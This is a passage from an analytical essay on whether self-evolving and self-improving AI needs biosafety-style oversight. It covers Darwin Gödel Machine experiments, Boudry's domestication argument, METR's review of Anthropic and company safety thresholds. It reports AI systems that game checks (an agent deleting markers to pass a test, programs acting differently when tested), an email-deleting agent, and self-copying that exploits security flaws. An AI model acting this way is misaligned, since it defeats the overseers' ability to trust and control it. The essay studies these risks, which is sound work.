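Lo and Zhao's mathematical model supports the claim about speed, with some limits. Under Darwinian evolution, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the individuals with the right behaviour are rare at the start, because selection can only spread what already exists. Inherited learning removes this problem. The full ranking, in which self-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest, holds when learning is effective enough. Generating more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain in the rate of adaptation grows roughly as

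$$2\ln n$$

where *n* is the number of variants. Going from 10 variants to 100 therefore doubles the gain instead of multiplying it by ten. On harder problems the gain approaches a ceiling.

The model measures time in generations, and AI generations are short. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds took a little over four hours each, so about 170 would pass between meetings of a committee that examined the latest version once a month. That is another reason for reviewers to set the loop's limits beforehand, including what the agents can access and what makes the run stop.

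### The proposed controls and their counterparts in biology

The April paper's abstract groups the safeguards under three aims: controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. The Brighter Side of News gives a fuller list, which includes the measures below. Most have a rough counterpart in biology.

| Proposed control | Nearest counterpart in biology | Where the match is weak |
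|---|---|---|
| Human approval before a system copies itself or sets itself up on new machines | A biosafety committee's approval before an experiment | Committees approve experiments, not each act of copying |
| Records of origin and review for adapters and merges | Registration of recombinant DNA work and records of strains | People can combine published weights without a laboratory |
| Routine tests for deception | None | A virus doesn't change its behaviour because it recognises a test |
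| Licensing | Registration of laboratories that hold listed dangerous pathogens | AI has no agreed list of dangerous systems |
| Staged release | Contained trials of genetically modified crops, followed by field trials | Nobody intends to release an enhanced pathogen at all |
| Audits | Laboratory inspections | Copies of a file are easier to hide than a laboratory |

Müller and colleagues also want ways for people to override a system, better protection against abuse, and more research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

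Deception tests are the most important addition, since nothing in biosafety practice deals with an organism that might behave well for its inspectors. Even very simple programs can evolve to behave differently when tested. When Richards penalised the 32-byte programs for running longer, some evolved to stop early during the test on polynomials but to skip the stop and copy themselves when they met another program. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, because the programs did better if they ran less during the test and more when they met another program.

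The paper's argument about imperfect control also applies to deception tests. If developers use a test to decide which versions survive, they select for passing the test, whether through honesty or better concealment. One partial remedy is to keep some tests out of the selection process and use them only to decide whether to stop. But if developers stop, adjust the system and run it again until it passes, those tests become part of the selection process too.

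The most original item on the list is treating adapters and merges as genetic material. Rana and Singh, who want measurable thresholds before any such controls apply, would do this by requiring lineage records. Investigators could use these records to trace a bad trait to its source and find the other systems that inherited it. The requirement would work much better for cooperative companies than for people with a reason to avoid it.

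### Support from research on open-ended AI and robots

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), the position paper that recounts the OpenClaw incident, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on natural selection. It concerns open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing things an observer finds new but can learn from. However much the observer knows at one moment, such a system will later produce something harder to predict.

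This is a problem for anyone who certifies a system once. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that reviewers expect from an output $A$, given what they know at time $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most they will accept. Certification fails if, for some later times $t'$ and $t^*$ with $t<t'<t^*$,

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

The formula describes a possible failure in which the system's earlier outputs look acceptable but its later ones aren't. It doesn't show how often to expect this. But under the definition of open-endedness, observers who have seen more of the system's history predict it better, so a second review halfway through should be better than the first. The paper therefore supports repeated review, with the initial approval as only the first stage.

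Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, and suggest ways to manage it. Developers could limit how much a system changes from one output to the next, or have people filter which outputs feed into later rounds. They might accept weaker safeguards in art or games than in science or robotics. Another incident shows why Sheth and colleagues don't want to rely on a user's instructions alone. An OpenClaw agent with access to an email inbox began deleting emails after its software, to save working memory, discarded an instruction to ask before acting. The user couldn't stop it remotely. The case is better evidence about fragile safeguards than about Darwinian selection, because the agent hadn't evolved or escaped.

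The paper asks policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, companies to assess catastrophic risks with outside parties, and research funders to press for attention to safety. The request to funders is the closest to how biology research is overseen. The paper also says it does not favor broad constraints on developing open-ended AI, so someone could accept all its recommendations and still oppose requiring a licence for every experiment with self-modifying code.

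Robot researchers had the idea of controlling reproduction earlier. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, considered physical robots that 3D printers and robot arms build from an evolving digital specification. Such robots might multiply until they exhaust local resources, or dismantle houses because a task rewards them for finding stone. They would need only animal-level intelligence to do serious harm, a point similar to the later one about rabies.

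Their main safeguard is centralised reproduction. Robots could reproduce only at one or a few centres, where staff would cap the number built per day and test each new robot before release. Staff could also inspect a robot's specification and destroy it before anyone built the body. A kill switch would shut down all reproduction. This was a considerable change from *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012), which described individuals deciding for themselves when and with whom to mate, and called this more natural than central control.

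Eiben and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard could fail. Robots might stop sharing their data, or evolve features that make people too fond of them to use the kill switch. They could also conceivably reproduce outside the centre, though the researchers consider this very unlikely. The researchers expect to keep adjusting the controls, in something like an arms race. Software would be harder to contain than robots, because an escaped robot needs motors, batteries and a factory to reproduce, while software needs only a suitable computer, and many of those already exist outside any central control.

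### Does control have to be complete?

Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes the requirement as "absolute and complete". The demand for complete control is the weakest part of the case, because review committees never achieve it, as the H5N1 experiments showed. If only complete control were useful, neither advance review nor any other proposed measure would be worth having.

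But the argument from antibiotics doesn't support such a strong demand. It applies when a control acts repeatedly on a population that is already copying itself with variation. A committee acts on proposals from researchers, so wrongly approving one dangerous experiment in ten doesn't breed AI that is better at fooling committees. Researchers may learn to describe their projects in ways that avoid review. That is a real problem, but it comes from human incentives, and institutions can penalise it.

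Even against a population that is copying itself, control can succeed without being complete. If each program leaves *R* copies, the population shrinks whenever a control removes more than a fraction

$$1-\frac{1}{R}$$

of them, provided that no variant can evade it. With two copies per program, anything above half is enough. This is roughly how people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. Software makes the requirement much harsher, though. A program that leaves 1,000 copies is beaten only by a control that removes more than 99.9 percent, so "nearly complete" is a reasonable demand once fast copying has begun.

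Medicine partly counters resistance by using several drugs at once. If one microbe in a million resists the first drug and one in a million resists the second, and the two traits are independent, only one in a trillion resists both. AI researchers could similarly combine network isolation, limited credentials and an outside monitor. This would work less well against designed variation than against random mutation, because a capable agent could look for ways around all the barriers together. It would also fail if one skill, such as finding software flaws, defeated every barrier.

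A system is much easier to control before it can copy itself outside the laboratory than afterwards. This supports strict advance review of experiments that could give a system that ability. It gives less support to reviewing every evolutionary search that runs on fixed tasks in a sandbox.

Imperfect review would still leave a risk that builds up over time. Suppose researchers run 100 risky experiments a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of an irreversible escape. Over ten years, the chance of at least one escape is about 63 percent. If reviewers cut the risk of each experiment by 90 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Nobody knows the real rates, and they could be far lower. But if they are similar to these, an imperfect committee would prevent most of the expected harm but fall far short of the assurance that Müller and colleagues want.

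## The case that AI bred by developers needs no special regime

The case for advance review assumes that some laboratory experiments have a real chance of producing AI that escapes and spreads. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that breeding AI in a laboratory makes this more likely. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they respond to Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will favour selfish AI. Boudry later made the same argument against Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, first in a blog post and then in a shorter *PNAS* commentary, *Domesticated, not feral* (July 2026).

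People can accept this argument and still worry about AI for other reasons. In a forum post about their joint paper, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry says Friederich is much more worried about AI risk than he is.

### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for evolution that Hendrycks relied on. But they argue that these conditions are too weak to predict which traits will evolve, since wolves in a forest and poodles in a kennel both meet them. Many dog breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

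The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape this control "go feral", and blind selection acts on them again. Boudry wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

By this test, today's AI is domesticated. Companies decide which systems to develop, release or drop. OpenAI chose to build GPT-5, for example; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Customers mostly want AI that is helpful and does what they ask, so a system that showed signs of selfishness would normally be at a disadvantage.

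Boudry and Friederich add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring and nobody chooses among them. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow improvements from other lineages. Müller and colleagues think this borrowing could make AI evolve faster, whereas Boudry and Friederich think it weakens natural selection by mixing the lines of descent. Both effects could be real, but I wouldn't put much weight on the second, because bacteria often swap genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

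### The Darwin Gödel Machine as a breeding programme

Müller and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a technique that brings AI closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry reads the same experiment as breeding, which seems right as a description. Researchers chose the coding benchmarks, the scores largely determined which agents had offspring, and no agent reproduced outside the experiment.

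The description is less reassuring when an agent can influence its own score, as the agent that deleted the markers did. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that language models show only the appearance of deception. In biology, a deceiver gains survival or offspring by sending false information, but fooling people has no effect on a deployed chatbot's future copies. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could benefit from deception, because a higher score gave it a better chance of having descendants. By Boudry's standard, deleting the markers was closer to real deception than a chatbot's false statements are.

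The agent had not acquired a drive to preserve itself, though. Boudry thinks such drives have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and the experiment does not contradict this. But the agent defeated the check without such a drive, by making two edits.

### Chess programs and many breeders

Müller and colleagues' main reply to the comparison with livestock is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which can erode control. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster without having become any harder to control.

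This shows that greater ability doesn't by itself produce a wish to escape. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent may be able to edit the software that supervises it. Boudry and Friederich also limit the comparison in *The Selfish Machine?*. They describe a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and say that the program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They add that companies are widely expected to have strong incentives to build AI with this awareness, because it would be more powerful.

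Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls breeding centrally when anyone can download and modify a model. Boudry replies that for most of farming's history, thousands of people bred dogs and crops to their own preferences without any central programme, and they were still breeders. He thinks the variety in their aims makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type, just as owners bred dogs in many different directions. If someone breeds AI to be addictive or to attack computers, the harm comes from that person's intentions and not from blind evolution.

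I think Boudry is right that having many breeders doesn't make selection blind. But a regulator worried about a rare catastrophe has to consider the most reckless breeder as well as the typical one, and more breeders means more chances that one of them is reckless. Breeders with different aims can also face the same pressures. For example, almost everyone who runs AI wants to spend less on computing.

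In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what that pressure can do. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. Every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, each with an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

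Over 25 rounds, average token use fell from 309 to 160 per problem, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. The agents had evolved instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", which stopped them from working through the problem. In a second market, which fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 percent. In a third group, the researchers replaced agents at random and accuracy didn't fall, so the copying process alone doesn't explain the drop. The agents never learned the rules of their market and got no feedback, so they couldn't have been planning anything.

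The experimenters were breeders in Boudry's sense, since they set the rules and controlled all the copying. They expected the result because they had picked two traits they knew were linked, but the worry is about links that nobody knows of. The agents became useless rather than dangerous, and anyone who checked their answers would have noticed. A developer who was thinking only about costs and didn't check could have bred the same agents.

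### Can domesticated AI be dangerous?

Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An AI that an army bred to kill as effectively as possible would still count as domesticated as long as people controlled its reproduction. Their argument is about whether natural selection will make AI selfish, so anyone who wants to conclude that AI breeding needs no special oversight has to show separately that the breeders will choose well and can recognise what they have bred.

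For the first of these, Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became much safer even though companies competed. Airlines that neglect safety can lose customers and court cases, and the settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But both industries are under strict safety regulation, and Boudry and Friederich count regulation and liability among the pressures that made them safer. The examples therefore show that competition need not ruin safety, but they don't show that an industry can do without rules. Boudry and Friederich also admit that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

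*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) presents a mathematical model of whether breeders can recognise what they have bred. In this model, AI systems design their own successors, but people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. This allocation is the system's fitness, $f$. People therefore control reproduction completely, as Boudry's definition of domestication requires.

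Harris first shows that fitness need not rise at all, because a capable system might design worse successors. It does approach the highest reachable value, $f^*$, if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself unchanged. Now suppose that people judge systems partly by impression, so that

$$f = c + d,$$

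where $c$ is genuine capability and $d$ is the extra credit a system gets by deceiving its evaluators. Selection then favours both. For instance, let an honest system have a capability of 10, and a deceptive one a capability of 9 plus 3 for deception. If both reproduce as locked copies and start out equally common, the deceptive system's advantage grows by a factor of 12/10 each generation. After 25 generations, it outnumbers the honest system by about 95 to 1, although it is less capable and people approved every copy.

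Boudry would object that AI companies don't behave this way. When a model appears deceptive, its developers retrain it, so deception should lower a system's fitness. That works for deception they detect, but any they miss still counts in the system's favour, and Harris's model doesn't include an estimate of how much they would miss. Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. This should help, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's check for fake tool calls was also automatic, and an agent still got around it.

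Self-improving AI also doesn't fit neatly into either category, domesticated or feral. Boudry and Friederich argue that if advanced AI planned its own development, the selection would not be blind, so there would be no evolutionary reason to expect selfishness. But the selection would not be under human control either. They set such scenarios aside because natural selection isn't the main danger in them. That is reasonable in a paper about natural selection, but a regulator would still have to deal with these scenarios.

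### What Boudry concedes

Boudry agrees that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous. He thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or deliberate release, and would then be very hard to stamp out. He doesn't expect this to cause human extinction, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and well-behaved AI could help hunt down feral AI.

He also supports the safety measures that Müller and colleagues propose against self-replicating AI. In his first post, he wrote that governments should probably ban such agents outright. In *What Does AI Want?* he endorses a narrower ban on releasing them into the wild, which would still allow a laboratory to build one. He also says there that he is open-minded about regulating AI to prevent unacceptable risks, as with other dangerous research such as virology.

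So both sides would stop people from releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about whether current laboratory research is bringing that danger close enough to justify new controls now.

### The "Wuhan moment"

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues discussed self-replication and uncontrolled evolution, then asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry thought the comparison overblown because AI has no evolutionary history like that of the virus behind COVID-19. That virus came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for hundreds of millions of years, under constant selection for spreading. Even if it leaked from a laboratory, he argued, it was only a few mutations away from a virus that had already spread successfully in the wild.

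Müller and colleagues replied in July that he had misread them. They agreed with him about the virus's past but said the similarity lay in the warning signs. In their view, people knew before the pandemic all the conceivable routes by which new diseases reach humans, and stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

Boudry answered that nobody could have mapped every route, let alone the specific mutations, and that many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He wrote that banning markets that sell exotic animals would have been sensible but would only have lowered the risk.

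Boudry has the stronger factual case, because "all conceivable routes" is too broad. But most safety rules work by lowering risk, so his last point is hardly an objection to having them. The argument about evolutionary history fits the ferret experiments well, since those started with a virus that was already deadly, but it is harder to apply to AI. A language model hasn't spent millions of years evolving to spread, but it has learned from a huge amount of human writing, including material on how computers work and how to break into them, so it could have skills useful for spreading that didn't come from selection. Müller and colleagues similarly argue that AI's ability to copy itself is not yet a product of evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

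### Precaution and judging by behaviour

The July reply also appeals to the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further, writing that because the range of expert opinion includes the possible collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to address the risks according to the worst outcomes in that range.

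Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm caution can do. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and for resistance to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He also cites several countries' suspension of the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine over blood clots, when COVID itself caused far more clots. He accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a long-standing critic of the principle, allows for an "anti-catastrophe principle".

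The Rio wording requires measures to be cost-effective, while planning for the worst outcome has no such limit and could justify stopping almost anything. Under the Rio wording, it is easy to defend cheap precautions, such as running self-modifying agents in a sandbox and recording their changes. Justifying a licence requirement for every experiment would take a better estimate of the danger than either side has.

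Müller and colleagues' stronger argument is that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour. Some simple statistics show how serious a limit this is. If an agent passes $n$ independent tests without a catastrophic failure, its true failure rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

The most thoroughly tested agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine attempted 200 problems. An agent that solved all 200 could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million tests. Both figures assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

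Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. *The Selfish Machine?* gives a less comforting example of breeders developing new potatoes that turned out to be poisonous. Such mistakes were tolerable because a bad potato harms a limited number of people and farmers can stop planting it. Whether mistakes in AI development are also tolerable depends on whether developers can contain a bad system.

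In their very short July reply, Müller and colleagues don't defend their reading of the Darwin Gödel Machine or respond to Boudry's points about chess programs and many breeders. In his rejoinder, Boudry doesn't discuss the experiments they cite, in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security flaws without authorisation. These experiments matter a good deal to his position, because a domesticated system that can copy itself has one of the main abilities it would need to go feral.

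### Evolutionary search as an ordinary method

Another practical objection applies whoever is right about domestication. Evolutionary search is a common way of solving problems, so a rule aimed at the method would cover a lot of harmless work. Genetic algorithms, an early form of it, date from the 1960s. As Boudry notes, they often do better than deliberate design on problems with too many combinations to check. Simulated evolution is also useful in science, and The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, would like more realistic simulations for testing hypotheses about evolution.

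Language models have made the method easier to use. Pilgrim and colleagues trace the idea of having a language model produce the variations to a 2023 paper on evolving programs, and report that researchers have used it widely since. Two of the tools they list, PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, evolve better instructions for language models. Pilgrim and colleagues don't oppose regulation, but a rule triggered by copying, variation and selection would have required them to get approval for their own experiment, which evolved agents that do arithmetic.

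Another tool on their list, AutoDAN, uses a genetic algorithm to find prompts that get around a model's safety training. Evolutionary search can therefore serve harmful purposes, so exempting it altogether would also be a mistake. AutoDAN and the arithmetic experiment differ in what they search for. A rule based on the method would also miss someone who used ordinary training to give a model the ability to copy itself.

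This objection is stronger against a crude rule than against the proposal by Müller and colleagues, which would mostly control copying and release. Rana and Singh likewise want an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the whole system around a model and fits into existing AI risk management. Defining the covered research by its outcome, as the 2012 influenza pause did, would make a rule less likely to include harmless work.

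## The case for overseeing AI developers instead of single experiments

Even a rule that defines research by its outcome needs a particular experiment to apply to. The ferret work had a protocol, funding and a start date, so a committee could review it before it began. Work inside a large AI company is harder to divide into experiments that a committee could review in advance. One agent might fix a fault in the training software while another tests a new mix of training data overnight, and an engineer combines the results the next morning. Neither task would alarm a reviewer, but a few thousand like them may add up to a much more capable model. People who favor overseeing developers instead of experiments think most of the risk comes from this kind of work.

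AISI describes AI R&D automation as a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces even more capable AI. It warns that this could lead sooner to abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave too little time to measure those abilities and test safeguards. As AI systems do more of the work, each generation also has more influence on the next. AISI adds that progress could also slow down.

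Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so a rule that applied only at release would start too late. Outsiders also learn about this research almost entirely from what companies choose to publish. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article about an October report on self-improving AI, called the report a rare look at how companies that warn of the technology's dangers are working to build it.

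### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public evidence about any one company. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a figure that relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is less precise, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

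The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. It drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are added, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but that this reading fails once the internal models are included. If so, a regulator who watched only public releases could have missed the acceleration.

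METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up in late 2025. It is much less sure how much of the speed-up AI explains, and thinks other factors probably contributed. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

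*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. This is probably the most important finding for forecasting, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The company told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

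### How much faster the researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a company's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done if its models improve twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. Let $g_c$ be the rate of improvement from computing power and $g_s$ the rate from algorithms. If the total rate doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor $m$, where

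$$g_c + m g_s = 2(g_c+g_s), \quad\text{so}\quad m = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}.$$

If the two sources were equally important at the start, $m$ is 3. If algorithms contributed twice as much as computing power, $m$ is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so extra labour helps less than proportionally. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter equally, which makes the rate of algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour. Labour then has to increase by a factor of $m^2$, or 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

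The answer depends a good deal on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for 70 percent and experiments for 30, the range before the last adjustment would be about 2.7 to 4.8. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure, but people are bad at estimating their own productivity. Anthropic says its eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the real gain.

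Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. If that is roughly right, the speed-up comes from thousands of ordinary tasks, and a committee approving or rejecting individual experiments would have little effect on it.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Some AI companies have written safety frameworks that name a level of automated research at which they will treat the risk differently. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions:

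- The company observes or expects that capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

In its IPO documents, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The published numbers don't settle this, since the central benchmark estimate of 1.9 is just below two and the confidence interval extends well to either side. The threshold's wording also leaves some room for interpretation. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level, so someone who counts only AI's contribution could say that the company is still some way from meeting it.

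The baseline is another source of disagreement. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate might be too high. A company that used a faster period as its baseline would reach the threshold later.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two capability levels. A model reached "High" if it helped OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The company then had to meet a stricter security standard. "Critical" meant either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that point OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal group would assess the model and advise the company's leadership, which would make the decision.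 A board committee would oversee the process.

Anthropic's trigger is a doubling of speed, while OpenAI's "Critical" trigger, which had the most serious consequence, was closer to a fivefold increase. The two measures differ, but a company moving at the pace METR estimated would be at about Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's "Critical" one. It would probably have passed OpenAI's "High" level some time ago. Two companies with the same degree of automation could therefore honestly report different levels of concern, so a common rule would need a single measure and a single baseline.

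### Can companies judge themselves?

One objection is that a company that benefits from moving fast also decides whether it is moving too fast. Anthropic has let outsiders examine its judgements more than most developers have, so its record shows how this arrangement can go wrong.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse, and Anthropic's summary of it had counted one missing response as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of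 evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

The August report raised a more serious problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public version would hardly have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

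METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation in several ways. Anthropic could redact non-public information without METR's consent, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

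Supporters of this kind of oversight can reply that the outside review worked in one important respect. METR had the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it publicly disagreed with the company about the threshold. Only ten months earlier, Toner and colleagues had described a field with almost no such information. Anthropic also has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could help other companies move faster too. But the redactions also protect trade secrets, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

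A government could get around this by reading the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But a subpoena would produce one set of documents from one company, and the research changes from month to month. Regular confidential reporting would be more useful, provided the agency receiving the reports had staff who could understand them.

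### Measurements, auditors and incident reports

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that such reports could include. Their main interest is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can change both. Agents produce more work for people to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But agents also leave extensive logs, a company can monitor them continuously in a way employees wouldn't accept, and automation can free up time for checking.

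Suppose engineers used to review every line of new code. If the amount of code rises eightfold and they review as much as before, they check only an eighth of it. They could use AI to review the rest, but then they need a way to know how often the AI reviewer is wrong.

Some of the proposed metrics address this directly:

| Metric | What it could help a reviewer find out | Who Chan and colleagues suggest should work on it |
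|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Where people have stopped making the important choices | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether the time that AI saves goes into checking its work | Companies; outside groups could build the tracking software |
| Retrospective studies of oversight | How many defects human review missed | Companies, though this takes the most effort |
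| Incidents of subversion by AI | Whether AI systems work around their controls | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to safety and how much to capabilities | Companies and governments; outside groups could make estimates from public sources |

Chan and colleagues warn against relying on any one of these indicators. Greater use of AI for high-stakes decisions might be harmless if the AI decides well, but would be worrying if reviewers were also finding more defects in its work. Safety research may also be harder to speed up than capabilities research because it is harder to measure, especially if a system hides its misbehaviour. The division of computing power between safety and capabilities research is one of the few simple indicators of whether safety is keeping up, which makes Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check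 of it more disappointing.

The United States has begun to set up voluntary oversight of this kind. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before a standard is agreed.

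It isn't yet clear how much the auditors will be able to see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators embedded in the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he supports independent evaluators with employee-like access. METR's experience suggests that auditors need more than access. Even an auditor that can read everything is in a weak position to contradict the company if it can publish little and the company can decline to hire it again.

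In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, compares AI development with virus research. He thinks officials let scientists pursue dangerous virus research without adequate safeguards, and that AI developers are now pushing ahead with similarly little restraint. But he rejects the remedy the government chose for virology in July, arguing that taking "that same extreme approach" to AI would stop American companies from developing it responsibly.

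Borelli instead wants mandatory reporting of AI incidents, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies' goodwill. He would also extend the president's executive order on AI cyber threats to cover systems that companies use only internally. He thinks AI may eventually need speed limits and brakes, but considers them impractical unless China accepts them too.

Borelli treats COVID-19 as the result of gain-of-function research, which is still in dispute, but his proposals don't depend on it. His better evidence includes a recent incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A rule that covered only released products would not have applied to them. He also cites a recent statement by 1,370 employees of leading AI companies, who see a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand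 or control it.

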